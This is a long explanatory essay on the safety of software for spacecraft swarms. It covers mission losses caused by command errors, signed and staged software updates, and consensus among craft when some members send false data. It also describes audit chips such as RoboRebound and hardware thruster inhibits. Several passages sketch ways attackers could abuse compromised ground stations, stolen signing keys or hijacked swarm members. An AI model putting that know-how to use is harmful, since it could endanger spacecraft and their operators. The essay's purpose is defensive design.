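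As a backup in case the last receiver failed, engineers had uploaded a program ten months earlier that would start transmissions automatically after about two months without a command. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) gives 5 May 1983 as the earliest date this could happen. But the program relied on the same pointing angles, so the later upload had probably disabled it too.

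Normally, staff at the antenna station loaded Viking's commands by hand from a teletype message, and two groups elsewhere in the network read them back and verified them. These checks could catch a typing error at the station but not a wrong memory address in the original message, which is almost certainly where the mistake was.

The Soviet Union lost Phobos 1 on its way to Mars six years later. On 29 August 1988 controllers meant to switch on a gamma-ray instrument. According to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), they instead sent a command that switched off the system controlling the craft's orientation. The solar panels turned away from the Sun, and nobody knew until the craft missed its next contact on 2 September. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeev, who headed the institute responsible, blamed a single missing character.

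A missing character in a command should not be enough to lose a spacecraft, as it was for Phobos 1. According to The Space Review, the faulty command switched off orientation control, which made sense only in ground tests, and the flight software had no safeguard against doing this in space. The engineer who sent the command was apparently kept off the shifts for the twin craft, Phobos 2, which punished one person for a mistake the software should have rejected.

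NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 because controllers made an error while correcting a mismatch too small to matter. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to September 2005, when controllers updated an antenna angle on two redundant control systems and entered it with slightly different precision. A later memory readout revealed the difference, and in June 2006 the team tried to make the two values match but wrote the new data to the wrong addresses.

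This corrupted two settings. One kept the solar arrays within their range of movement, and the other pointed the antenna at Earth in an emergency. Neither error had a visible effect for five months. On 2 November, a routine command drove one array against its mechanical stop. Fault protection treated the array as stuck and turned the craft to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, which triggered the software's overcharge response and stopped it from charging. The other battery could not power the craft alone. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers could see none of this because the antenna was pointing away from Earth.

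The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but the procedures were not thorough enough to catch the error. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the board recommended, among other things, a more thorough review of every non-routine change to stored data before anyone sends it. The board also noted that NASA had cut staff and budgets as it extended the mission. It found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss but judged that they can raise the risk. Viking 1 was also an old mission with a small team, which no longer had the computers that once sent and verified commands automatically. A swarm that lasts ten years may well end up in the same position, with more spacecraft to look after.

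### How engineers repaired Voyager 1

NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the best argument for keeping distant machines changeable. On 14 November 2023 it began sending unreadable data, but it still received commands. In early March 2024 engineers sent a command that prompted one of its computers to return a copy of its memory, which they used to find the corrupted part (NASA, 2024).

A chip failed on Voyager 1, and some of the code that packages data for transmission was lost. The engineers could not repair the chip, and no other space in the memory could hold all the lost code, so they split it into sections, stored them in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes the first step, on 18 April, when they moved the part that handles engineering data. A signal takes 22.5 hours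 to reach Voyager 1 and as long to return, so they learned on 20 April that the repair had worked.

Other missions have survived in the same way. After the Venus orbiter Magellan lost contact twice in August 1990, for 15 and then 17 hours, controllers sent software that would reset the system if contact was lost again. Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe, lost the star tracker it used for pointing in November 1999. Its team spent months devising a way to control the craft without the tracker, and the probe flew past a comet in September 2001.

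None of these repairs was urgent. Voyager 1 could wait five months because it had nothing nearby to hit. A faulty craft in a close swarm may need repair sooner, although passively safe orbits can give engineers more time.

The Voyager repair also complicates the case for restricting updates, because the engineers had to be able to write code to almost any place in the computer's memory and change whatever referred to it. But writing to the wrong place in memory ended the Viking 1 and Mars Global Surveyor missions.

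### Getting a new version on board

A spacecraft can reject software from strangers by requiring a digital signature. The mission team uses a function to reduce the new file to a short number, called a digest. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different digest. The team uses a secret key to turn the digest into a signature. The spacecraft carries a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them.

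Some small satellites use a method that needs less computation, in which one secret key both makes and checks the code that authenticates a message. *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* (Thummala, Rice and Falco, 2026) describes a CubeSat that might share such a key with its only ground station, keep it in rewritable memory and never replace it. The risk is greater for a swarm whose members all share one key, because an attacker who extracts it from one member can forge messages to all of them.

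The program that checks signatures also needs protection, because an update that replaced it could remove the check. Engineers can put this program in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture, and have the processor run it first at every power-up. The program then starts the flight software only if the software's signature is valid. Any mistake in the program is permanent, so it should be short enough to test exhaustively.

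The choice of signature method may be permanent too. Thummala and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft launched in 2025 with hardware for RSA signatures that use 4,096-bit keys. That is a cautious choice today, but quantum computers or new attacks could weaken these signatures during a 15-year mission, and nobody could replace the hardware.

An update can also fail without an attacker. A spacecraft can guard against this by keeping two complete copies of its software. It runs one and writes the new version over the other, so an interrupted upload leaves the working copy untouched. Many small satellites lack this protection because a second copy takes up scarce memory. They run one large program and replace all of it at a restart. If the replacement is faulty, the craft may never start again.

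The second copy is most useful if the new version begins with a trial period. The craft restarts with the new software and a timer starts. If nobody confirms the update before the timer runs out, the craft restarts with the old version. The new software must not be able to control the timer, for the same reason that a crashed program should not be able to change its watchdog.

A fresh command from Earth is a better confirmation of new software than a self-test, because it can arrive only if the link still works. A self-test might miss an error like Viking 1's, because the computer would be working normally while the antenna pointed the wrong way. With one contact a day, a craft at Mars would need a trial of at least two days, so that people could study its first report and reply at the next contact. If solar conjunction began during the trial, the craft would go back to its old software unnecessarily,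 but this would usually only cause a delay.

Such a trial would probably have saved Viking 1 if the saved copy included the antenna angles as well as the programs. It might have saved Phobos 1 if it had ended before the batteries ran down. It would not have saved Mars Global Surveyor, because the corrupted settings had no effect for five months, and no mission keeps an update on trial for that long. The board's recommendation would have been more likely to save it, since a reviewer comparing the addresses with a memory map could have noticed that they belonged to other settings.

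Restoring the old software after a trial also does not undo what the new software did. The old version can return within a minute, but any propellant the new one burned is gone, and the craft may be on a different path. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a craft only while the swarm is in passively safe orbits and by keeping that craft's thrusters disabled until they have confirmed the update.

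### Old versions and mixed versions

An attacker who cannot sign new software may be able to send an old version that the team signed before discovering a weakness in it. To prevent this, the craft can store a version number that only goes up, and refuse any software with a lower number.

This rule conflicts with the trial period if the craft raises its stored version number too early. Suppose a craft running version 7 receives version 8. If it raises the number to 8 immediately, it can't return to version 7 if the trial fails. It should raise the number only after the team on Earth has confirmed the update. If the team finds a fault in version 8 a month later, it can sign the old program again as version 9.

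With a swarm, unlike a single spacecraft, operators can update one craft and watch it before updating the others. The best craft to start with is one that is far from its neighbours and that the swarm can spare. If each trial lasts a week, updating nine craft one at a time takes nine weeks. Updating one, then two, then the last six takes three weeks but puts those six at risk at the same time.

While an update spreads through the swarm, some craft run the old version and others the new one, and both versions must interpret messages the same way. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software gave thruster data in pound-seconds instead of newton-seconds, a difference of a factor of about 4.4. The craft reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometres instead of at least 140, and the atmosphere destroyed it. If an update changed a unit in the messages between swarm members,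 the first craft to receive it could misjudge every distance its neighbours reported. Engineers therefore have to test the new version both by itself and with the old one.

An update can also take a long time to send. Thummala and colleagues calculate that a CubeSat with a 9.6-kilobit-per-second uplink and ten minutes of contact a day can receive at most about 720 kilobytes a day. At that rate, a 30-megabyte program would take six weeks to reach one craft, and more than a year to reach nine if each needed its own upload. Teams can send just the differences between the old and new versions, but only if they know exactly what is in the craft's memory. On Voyager 1 and Mars Global Surveyor, the memory was not what the engineers had assumed.

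### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows only that someone with the right key signed that exact file. The program could still be wrong or unsuited to the craft's present condition, and the person using the key may not have had permission. The commands that ended all three Mars missions came from the missions' own controllers, so they would have carried valid signatures.

In February 2022, attackers gained access to trusted ground systems in Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network and sent legitimate management commands. These commands erased the memory of tens of thousands of customers' terminals, as Thummala and colleagues describe, but the satellite was unharmed. Investigators had to collect terminals from several countries and examine them in a laboratory to find out what had happened, and nobody can do that with a swarm at Mars.

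The damage attackers could do through a ground station depends on what the station can authorise. If the team signs software on a separate computer that never connects to a network, attackers at the station can delay an update or send an old one, but they cannot sign a new one. They may still be able to send ordinary commands, including manoeuvres. Thummala and colleagues point out that a small unauthorised burn can look like air drag and still move a craft by kilometres over several weeks.

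A stolen signing key is worse, because every signature check on board will then accept the attacker's software. One defence is to require more than one key. Suppose three people hold separate keys and the craft needs signatures from any two of them. If each key has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of two or more being stolen is about 1 in 3,400. The mission can still make repairs if one key holder is ill or has lost a key. If each key is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time, the two-of-three rule blocks updates less than 1 percent of the time, while a rule requiring all three would block them 14 percent of the time.

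But if all three key holders keep their keys on the same company network, one break-in may expose them all. Extra signatures also do little to catch honest mistakes if everyone approves the file based on the same review. The second key holder should run a separate test, ideally on a simulator loaded with a recent copy of the craft's memory.

If a key is stolen, the team can send a signed order telling the spacecraft to stop accepting it, but the order has to arrive before the attacker's software does. It would help to make every new version wait on board for a week before it could run, so that the other key holders could discover the attacker's version and cancel it. The wait would also delay urgent repairs, and a clever attacker would start it just before solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts radio contact and a cancellation might not get through.

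Recovering from an attack is harder than recovering from a broken chip. Thummala and colleagues warn that operators may be unable to tell whether they have restored a trustworthy system or merely one that works. Voyager's engineers could trust the copy of the memory they received because nobody had a reason to fake it, but malicious software could send back a clean copy of the program it had replaced. The program in read-only memory could provide better evidence by calculating a digest of the software at every start and signing the result with a key that the flight software could not read.

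This suggests dividing authority by what a change can do. The daily operations team could adjust ordinary settings, within ranges and memory areas that the craft enforces. That rule would have stopped a battery routine from overwriting an antenna table. Replacing a program would need two keys, a trial and a waiting period. Writing anywhere in memory, which saved Voyager 1, would need the most signatures and would stay locked until something had broken. Even then, no key should be able to change the limits that protect other spacecraft, which is a reason to build those limits into circuits.

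### Updates that travel between craft

Passing updates from neighbour to neighbour solves much of the uplink problem. Earth can send the 30-megabyte program once, in six weeks, and the swarm can copy it over its own, much shorter links. A neighbour may also be the only route to a craft with a broken ground radio, as it was for one of the Starling satellites. If radiation corrupts a craft's software, a neighbour may hold a good copy and could supply it without waiting for Earth.

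The same links can spread a bad version faster than people can react. If every updated craft passes the program to one new neighbour each hour, the number of craft with it doubles hourly. A whole swarm of nine would have it within four hours, and a swarm of a thousand within about ten. With one contact a day, operators on Earth might not learn of a problem until every craft had the bad version and none was left with the old one to help the others.

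If each craft checks the mission team's signature on an update and ignores any approval from the craft that delivered it, a compromised neighbour can withhold or damage the update but cannot forge one. A faulty update that the team signed would still spread. To control where it runs, the team can let any craft pass the file to any other but have each craft run it only after receiving a signed permission from Earth that names that craft and that version. The permission is far smaller than the program, so even a slow link can carry it.

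Swarms that learn from experience complicate this, because their behaviour can change without a new program. In federated learning, each satellite trains its own copy of an AI model and shares the changes, and the group combines them into a new model for every satellite. In *On-Orbit Space AI*, a survey of such methods, Wang (2026) argues that missions should treat each new model as a controlled update, with a record of what changed, a staged release and a way to restore the previous model. Wang also warns that radiation can corrupt the data unnoticed and that some satellites may be compromised.

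If a swarm averages its members' proposed changes, one bad member can distort the result. Suppose eight satellites propose changing a value in the model by 0.01 and a ninth, faulty or hostile, proposes 10. The average is 1.12, more than a hundred times what the healthy members proposed. The median is 0.01. Using the median protects against one extreme value, but not against a majority of bad members or a small bias that one member repeats for months.

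An update can also be a neural network, like the one the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) sent to a CubeSat in orbit. These networks are so hard to verify that whoever signs one has to rely mostly on tests.

### A spacecraft that takes no commands

AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, may launch a spacecraft whose software no one can change from the ground. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) reports that the company plans for Autonomy-1 to complete its whole mission after separating from the rocket without any commands from the ground. The spacecraft would send telemetry to Earth, but chief executive Matt Gialich has said that it might not carry a receiver for commands.

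The company plans to test its autonomy software, Solo, on another spacecraft first, DeepSpace-2. Solo will run in shadow mode, making decisions without carrying them out, so engineers can compare its choices with what the craft does. SpaceNews' *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft* gives a launch date of late 2026, on the rocket carrying the IM-3 lunar lander, followed by a flight past a near-Earth asteroid. When Wall wrote in September 2026, neither spacecraft had flown. Shadow mode is a sensible first step, but it cannot show how Solo would perform after its own mistakes, because Solo's decisions never move the craft.

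AstroForge has reason to distrust ground links. A wrongly configured ground antenna blocked all commands and data for about the first four hours with its earlier spacecraft, Odin, according to IFLScience's *We Ran Into Some Massive Issues*. The team did not know whether the craft's power amplifier was on and tried to switch it on from Earth, but eventually lost the craft. A spacecraft that needed no commands could have switched on its own amplifier despite the antenna fault.

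With no receiver on Autonomy-1, nobody can send it a malicious program, use a stolen key against it or overwrite its antenna angles by mistake. Someone could still tamper with it before launch or send false signals to any sensor it uses for navigation. Nobody could correct its software in flight, so the software would have to be right at launch, and a failure like Voyager 1's would be permanent. DART's controllers could not correct its software in flight either.

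Radio rules also complicate launching a craft without a receiver. In 1980, controllers switched off the Viking 1 orbiter's transmitters before they lost control of it, to satisfy international agreements on uncontrolled transmissions. NASA also required its spacecraft to accept commands that turn their transmitters on and off, and Mudgway reports that engineers needed a waiver for the Viking lander's automatic transmissions. One of their arguments was that the program would switch the transmitter off in 1996. A craft without a receiver would need a similar timer, which nobody could correct after launch either.

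For a single small craft on its way to an asteroid, this may be a reasonable gamble, since the company mostly risks its own hardware. It would be harder to justify for a swarm, whose members could hit one another. A swarm also cannot give up receivers, because its members need them to exchange positions and plans. If those links can also carry software, an attacker who controls one member can try to change the rest, even though none of them accepts commands from Earth. A swarm would get the benefit AstroForge wants only if messages between members could never alter their programs, but it would then lose its last means of repair.

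## How can a swarm disable a member that has been taken over?

Signature checks can stop a compromised member from changing its neighbours' software, but that member can still send them false data and fire its own thrusters. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots, recommends that designers of robot fleets assume from the start that some members are compromised. The design then has to let healthy members make good decisions despite that data, and it has to include a way to stop a craft that is heading for them.

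### How many liars a swarm can outvote

A member with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave these faults their name. It describes a group of generals besieging a city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. NASA paid for part of the research, which was about building reliable computers.

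Suppose three craft, A, B and C, must all make the same move, and A gives the order. B receives "climb" from A, but C reports that A ordered "descend". B cannot tell whether C sent a false report or A gave two different orders. B has to obey A in case C has been taken over. But C has to obey A for the same reason, so if A has been taken over, it can send B up and C down.

Adding a fourth craft, D, solves the problem. B, C and D share the orders they received from A, and each follows the majority. If only C sends false reports, B still has two true reports and one false one. If A sends conflicting orders, B, C and D all end up with the same three reports and make the same choice, though it may be a poor one.

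Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may send false messages. Starling's four satellites or SunRISE's six could therefore tolerate one such member, and a swarm of nine could tolerate two. The group needs just as many members even if they only have to act within ten minutes of one another. With Lamport's method, one order takes 9 messages among four craft, but 400 among nine craft that must tolerate two members sending false messages.

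Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit. If A signs its orders, C cannot forge one, and if A sends B and C conflicting orders, they can detect this by comparing the signed copies. But each craft needs its own key, because craft that share a key can forge one another's orders.

These methods assume that every message arrives and that a craft notices when one is missing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OrbitBFT* that a satellite in a large constellation typically has links to only four neighbours, so a single bad satellite can prevent agreement by refusing to pass messages on. In their design, the satellites in each orbital plane first agree among themselves, because the links within a plane are stable. The leaders of the planes then settle the result with each other, and messages can go through a neighbouring plane to avoid a satellite that blocks them.

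OrbitBFT worked in simulation, but it is weaker against a concentrated attack. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of 100 satellites can tolerate 33 compromised members, wherever they are. If the same satellites fly in ten planes of ten, OrbitBFT tolerates only three in each plane, so four in one plane could defeat it. It also assumes that compromised satellites cannot surround a healthy one for long, because satellites in different planes keep moving past one another. That assumption may not hold for craft in close formation, which keep the same neighbours.

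### Ignoring the extreme values

A swarm sometimes has to agree on a number, such as the time of a burn. In resilient consensus, each craft discards the f highest and f lowest values it receives from its neighbours, averages the rest with its own, and repeats this until the swarm agrees. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) explain this rule in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*.

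For example, suppose a craft proposes a burn in 101 seconds, and its neighbours propose 100, 102, 103 and 900. The plain average is 261, but if the craft discards the 900 and the 100, the average is 102. With enough links between the craft, the final value always stays within the range of the honest craft's first proposals. A compromised craft can still pull the value towards either end of that range, so the method works best when the honest craft already nearly agree.

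The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues describe a network in two halves. With ten craft, each would have links to the four others in its own half and to one in the other half. An attacker would have to remove five craft to split this network. But if the two halves start with different values, every craft discards the only value it receives from the other half, so the halves never agree even when no craft sends false values.

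To avoid such a stalemate, the network must be r-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of craft, at least one group contains a craft with r or more neighbours outside that group. If r is at least 2f + 1, the rule works even when up to f of each craft's neighbours send false information, including different information to different craft.

A network of n craft can be at most n/2-robust, rounded up. For nine craft the maximum is 5, which is enough to tolerate two liars. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) worked out the fewest links needed to reach this maximum. At least six of the nine craft must all be directly linked to one another. If liars can only broadcast, so that everyone hears the same lie, a suitable network of nine can tolerate four of them. In a swarm whose members have only four links each, like the satellites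 in OrbitBFT, this rule is guaranteed to work against only one liar per neighbourhood.

### Learning which neighbours to trust

Comparing messages fails when most of them are false, so Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) use physical evidence instead in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*. Each robot repeatedly scores every incoming link from 0 (looks compromised) to 1 (looks honest). It distrusts all links at first and accepts one only when the scores show, with a chosen level of confidence, that their true average is above one half. The test stays valid however often the robot repeats it, so at 95 percent confidence a compromised link has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being accepted. Individual scores can be unreliable, as long as they are better than chance.

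In a hardware test, five honest robots had to agree on a direction. Three malicious robots each invented two extra identities, giving them nine identities against the honest robots' five. The honest robots could detect the invented identities because their radio signals came from the same directions as signals from the robots that invented them. In 35 trials, the honest robots never trusted a false identity, and they needed about 40 readings per link to classify every link correctly. With an earlier method, in which robots trust links at first, they accepted about 70 false messages per trial and chose a bad direction every time. In simulations with 500 honest and 500 malicious robots, honest robots using the new method still trusted no malicious ones.

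This is strong evidence that a minority can protect itself from strangers, but the method assumes that the set of compromised links never changes. In a spacecraft swarm, an attacker may take over a member that has behaved well for years. If a craft's first 1,000 scores averaged 0.75 and then fell to 0.25, a plain average would take another 1,000 readings to fall to 0.5. Readings may also be slow to collect in space. At one per 90-minute orbit, 40 would take two and a half days.

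### Why ignoring a craft does not stop it

Healthy members of an ordinary computer network can neutralise a member that sends false messages by ignoring it, but a robot can still do damage with its motors when the others ignore it. As an example of physical damage by robots, *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gandhi, 2024) cites a 2021 fire at an automated grocery warehouse in London, which crashed robots started and which caused £35 million of damage.

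Healthy spacecraft can try to dodge a hostile one. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) and *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) extend barrier-function filters to keep healthy vehicles safe whatever a hostile vehicle does, but this works only if the healthy vehicles can manoeuvre well enough. If two identical spacecraft are already closing on each other, the one being chased can match its pursuer's acceleration, but that does not cancel the closing speed. Stopping the pursuer's thrusters would be safer, but this requires a part on board the pursuer that whoever has taken it over does not control.

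### How RoboRebound disables a robot

In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) add parts of this kind to ground robots. Their goal is bounded-time interaction, a guarantee that a compromised robot can act on the world only for a limited time before it shuts down. They do not try to prevent every wrong action, because robots have limited speed and usually need time to do serious damage.

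Each robot carries two small chips with fixed programs. One, the sensor node, sits between the sensors and the main computer. The other, the actuator node, sits between the main computer and the motors and handles all radio messages. The main computer cannot reprogram or restart either chip.

The main computer keeps a log of its sensor readings, messages and motor commands. It could falsify this log, so each chip keeps a digest of everything that passes through it. When a new item d passes, the chip updates its digest h:

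new h = H(old h, d)

H is a digest function like those used for signing software. If the main computer later changes, omits or invents a single entry, the log's digest will no longer match the chip's.

Every few seconds the robot must request an audit from other robots. It sends them the latest part of its log, its program's state at the start of that part, and the digests its chips have certified. Each auditor loads the state into its own copy of the program and replays the logged inputs. If the outputs match the log and the log matches the digests, the auditor's actuator node issues a token. The token names both robots and carries a time from the audited robot's actuator node, so the robots do not have to synchronise their clocks.

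To keep operating, a robot needs tokens from f + 1 others, where f is the largest number of compromised robots that the design must withstand. At least one token therefore comes from a robot that has not been compromised. Tokens expire after a fixed time. If the actuator node has fewer than f + 1 unexpired tokens, it forces the robot into safe mode, for example by disconnecting the motors.

A robot that fails an audit, refuses one, or drives out of radio range runs out of tokens, so nobody has to accuse it or order it to stop. The actuator node also limits how often a robot can request audits, to prevent a compromised robot from keeping the others too busy to audit one another.

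### What the tests showed

Gandhi and colleagues first simulated an attack on 125 unprotected robots travelling as a group to a destination. Ten compromised robots impersonated others and reported false positions between the healthy robots and the destination. The healthy robots stayed away to avoid colliding with robots that were not there. The team also examined 34 published methods of coordinating robots and found a form of this weakness in every one.

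They then simulated 25 robots with one compromised member. Without protection, its false reports were still keeping the others away from the destination when the simulation ended after 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot began failing its audits immediately and shut down soon afterwards, when its tokens expired. The others ended up roughly where they would have been without the attack. In the team's simulations of the system's overhead, no robot crashed and no healthy robot went into safe mode.

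A compromised robot can misbehave for at most the lifetime of a token, which must be longer than the interval between audits. That interval was 4 seconds in most of the tests.

The team also built the two chips into a wheeled robot. The chips cost about €3.16 each, and their programs are 106 and 145 lines long, short enough for engineers to check carefully. From measurements on the chips, the team calculated that a robot with ten neighbours and f = 3 would, in the worst case, use 17 percent of the actuator node's capacity and 6 percent of the sensor node's. The tests show that cheap chips can handle the load, but the evidence that the whole defence stops an attack comes from simulation.

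### What an audit cannot catch

RoboRebound assumes that an attacker can reprogram the main computer but cannot alter the hardware or read the chips' secret keys. This assumption is more plausible after launch, when nobody can physically reach the craft, but a supplier could still tamper with a chip before launch. All the chips in a group use the same keys, so an attacker who extracted them from one chip could forge tokens for every robot.

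An audit also shows only that a robot did what its program prescribes. If the program itself is wrong, the auditors' copies will produce the same wrong outputs and approve them. DART would probably have passed such audits until it collided, because its software ran as written on readings from its own GPS receiver. RoboRebound therefore helps against compromised software, but not against a defect that all members share or a bad update that they have all installed.

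Replay works only if a program always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and some AI software does not. Small chips would also have trouble processing the data from sensors such as laser scanners, and could have the same trouble with cameras like those Starling uses to find its neighbours.

### A disabled spacecraft keeps moving

*REBOUND*, an earlier system from the same research group, relies on inertia and heat capacity keeping many machines from changing state quickly. This gives it time to recover from a fault before the fault does much harm. A warehouse robot rolls to a halt when its motors lose power, but a spacecraft keeps moving when its thrusters do.

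A 100-kilogram craft with a 1-newton thruster accelerates at 0.01 metres per second squared. If a compromised craft of this kind accelerates towards a neighbour for 60 seconds before its actuator node disables it, it will have moved 18 metres and will still be drifting at 0.6 metres per second. The table shows what happens if the neighbour starts 100 metres away, has the same kind of thruster and begins to dodge only when the compromised craft shuts down. The table's calculations ignore the curvature of the orbits.

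| Time until shutdown | Distance moved | Speed afterwards | Time left before impact | Distance the neighbour can move aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m/s | 995 seconds | About 5 km |
| 60 seconds | 18 m | 0.6 m/s | 137 seconds | 93 m |
| 120 seconds | 72 m | 1.2 m/s | 23 seconds | 2.7 m |
| More than 141 seconds | 100 m | – | None | – |

A one-minute limit would therefore help a lot at this distance, because the disabled craft could no longer follow its target and its path would be easy to predict. With a two-minute limit, the neighbour might not even get its solar panels out of the way.

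Passively safe orbits need a much shorter limit. In the earlier example of two satellites above Earth, this thruster could remove the radial gap between them in eight seconds, only twice the interval between RoboRebound's audits.

Neighbours would also have to track the disabled craft with their own sensors, because RoboRebound's actuator node cuts off the radio as well as the motors. On a spacecraft, losing the radio would also prevent engineers on Earth from repairing it. A version for space would need a decoding circuit that lets a few vital commands bypass the main computer.

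### When radiation looks like treachery

If radiation corrupts a command in the main computer, the log no longer matches the replay, and no honest auditor will issue a token. In RoboRebound, later audits fail too, because each one has to start from the last state that passed and therefore replays the faulty entry.

A few such errors could stop a whole swarm. Suppose nine craft operate with f = 2, so each needs tokens from three others, and each suffers one such error a year on average. The first craft would shut down after about 41 days. After about a year, only three would be left. Each would have only two working neighbours, so all three would also run out of tokens and shut down, although nothing was wrong with them.

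*Swarm Oracle* (2025) points out that other members often cannot distinguish an accident from an attack, since a dirty sensor and a compromised robot can send the same false reading. Its reputation system gives an unreliable robot less weight instead of excluding it, and the robot can regain its standing if it recovers. This works well for measurements, but letting a suspect craft keep using its thrusters is much riskier.

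A better compromise for a spacecraft would be to disable the thrusters, restart the computer from read-only memory and let the craft earn tokens again. Each restart would give a real attacker another chance to misbehave, so the craft should get only a few before it has to wait for operators on Earth. Error-correcting memory would also make accidental shutdowns rarer.

### Audits over weak links

In the simulation with 25 robots, each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second, and the robot had to send all of it to f + 1 auditors. With audits every 4 seconds, each transfer is about 3 kilobytes, but with one audit a minute it would be 48 kilobytes, close to the size at which files often failed to arrive over Starling's network. Camera data would take up far more space. One uncompressed picture of a million pixels, at one byte per pixel, is as large as 21 minutes of the robots' log.

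Lost contact is a more serious problem than the amount of data. A healthy craft cannot collect tokens while it is behind an asteroid or its antenna points the wrong way. If tokens last longer than the longest normal gap in contact, the healthy craft survives, but a hijacked craft can also misbehave for that long. Even a five-minute gap would allow the collision in the table.

Spacecraft coast most of the time, which suggests a way to avoid this conflict. The actuator node could block only the thrusters when the tokens run out, and unblock them when new ones arrive. A craft could then coast out of contact for hours without harm, but it could not make an urgent burn to avoid a collision until its neighbours had audited it.

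### When most of the members are compromised

If members can vote to remove one another, an attacker who has taken over some of them can use those votes against healthy robots. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested such votes in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. Their simulated robots had to estimate how much of a floor was white. Each robot listed the members it suspected, and a shared ledger removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. Even healthy robots sometimes voted out other healthy robots, because the white tiles were clustered and this made honest estimates differ.

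In one experiment, researchers started with 12 healthy robots, added compromised ones, and replaced each robot the swarm removed with two more compromised ones. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out the healthy robots, and the compromised share reached up to 100 percent. The ledger could also stall once the healthy robots were gone, which prevented further removals. When newcomers first had to supply ten valid estimates, the compromised share still rose as high as 80 percent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding compromised robots. Single runs that started with eight real robots followed a similar pattern.

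Probation helps against newcomers, but a spacecraft swarm usually has a fixed membership. An attacker would take over members that already have a vote.

RoboRebound does not remove members by vote, but a large enough group of compromised members can still defeat it. In a swarm of nine with f = 2, four compromised craft can keep one another running, because each can get the three tokens it needs from the other three. If six are compromised, each of the three healthy craft has only two healthy neighbours. The attacker can then shut down the healthy craft by withholding tokens, while its own craft continue to fly.

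A higher f makes this attack harder but increases the risk of accidental shutdowns. With f = 4, an attacker would need to take over six craft to keep them running, but every healthy craft would need tokens from five of its eight neighbours.

No choice of f helps if all nine craft run the same software and one flaw lets an attacker into all of them. The compromised craft would then approve one another's logs indefinitely. Only something outside the swarm's software could stop them, such as a fixed limit on each thruster or a permission from Earth that expires if no signal arrives to renew it.

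## Which limits can be built between the computer and the thrusters?

A fixed limit on a thruster can hold even if an attacker controls every program in the swarm. On crewed spacecraft and rockets, engineers already put separate devices between a command and a dangerous action. People on board or on the ground can usually step in when one of those devices acts, so a distant swarm would need versions that work without human help.

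### Several switches for one action

An inhibit is a device, such as a valve or a switch, that blocks a hazardous action. For crewed spacecraft, NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) requires at least three independent inhibits to stop propellant escaping from the tanks after fuelling and before the propulsion system is activated. Two are enough later, while the craft is docked or on a planet's surface. NASA accepts two because each extra closed valve adds risk. The valve may fail to reopen, and propellant trapped between closed valves expands as it warms.

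Thruster valves need electrical inhibits too. If accidentally powering a part could cause a catastrophe, the standard requires two separately controlled switches in series. Engineers may not put both on the return wire, which carries current back from the part. If that wire touched the craft's metal frame, current could return through the frame, bypass both switches and open the valve. NASA cites a thruster that stuck on during the Gemini flights of the 1960s as a sign that constant power at the valve adds risk.

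A second switch makes accidental firing much less likely and failure to fire slightly more likely. Suppose each switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking on and the same chance of sticking off, and the two fail independently. Adding the second switch cuts the chance of an accidental firing from one in a thousand to one in a million, but raises the chance that the thruster will not fire when needed from one in a thousand to about one in 500.

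For a swarm, separate control of the two switches matters most, because if the flight software can turn on both, a corrupted version of it can too.

Explosive devices on spacecraft have stricter safeguards. NASA (2023) recommends enough inhibits that no two faults together can kill the crew, and notes that this often takes little extra hardware. A companion bulletin, NASA (2023), separates arming, which powers the last switches and the logic that controls them, from firing, which sends current to the explosive. The arming circuit ideally sits in a separate assembly. Thrusters could work the same way, with the flight software sending the firing command and a separate circuit arming the valves only during a planned burn.

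### The spacecraft inside ESA's cargo ship

ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was a 20.7-tonne cargo ship that docked with the International Space Station by itself. Its main computer consisted of three identical machines that checked one another but ran the same software. A separate Monitoring and Safing Unit guarded against a failure of all three. According to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006), the unit had its own computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant.

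According to a later ESA blog post, the unit tracked the ship's speed, distance and angle of approach. If the main computer failed during the approach, or the ship's movements endangered the station, the unit disconnected the normal control system. It then fired its thrusters to move the ship away and turned the solar panels towards the Sun. Controllers in Toulouse and astronauts on the station could also trigger the escape. DART's collision-avoidance software had no sensors of its own.

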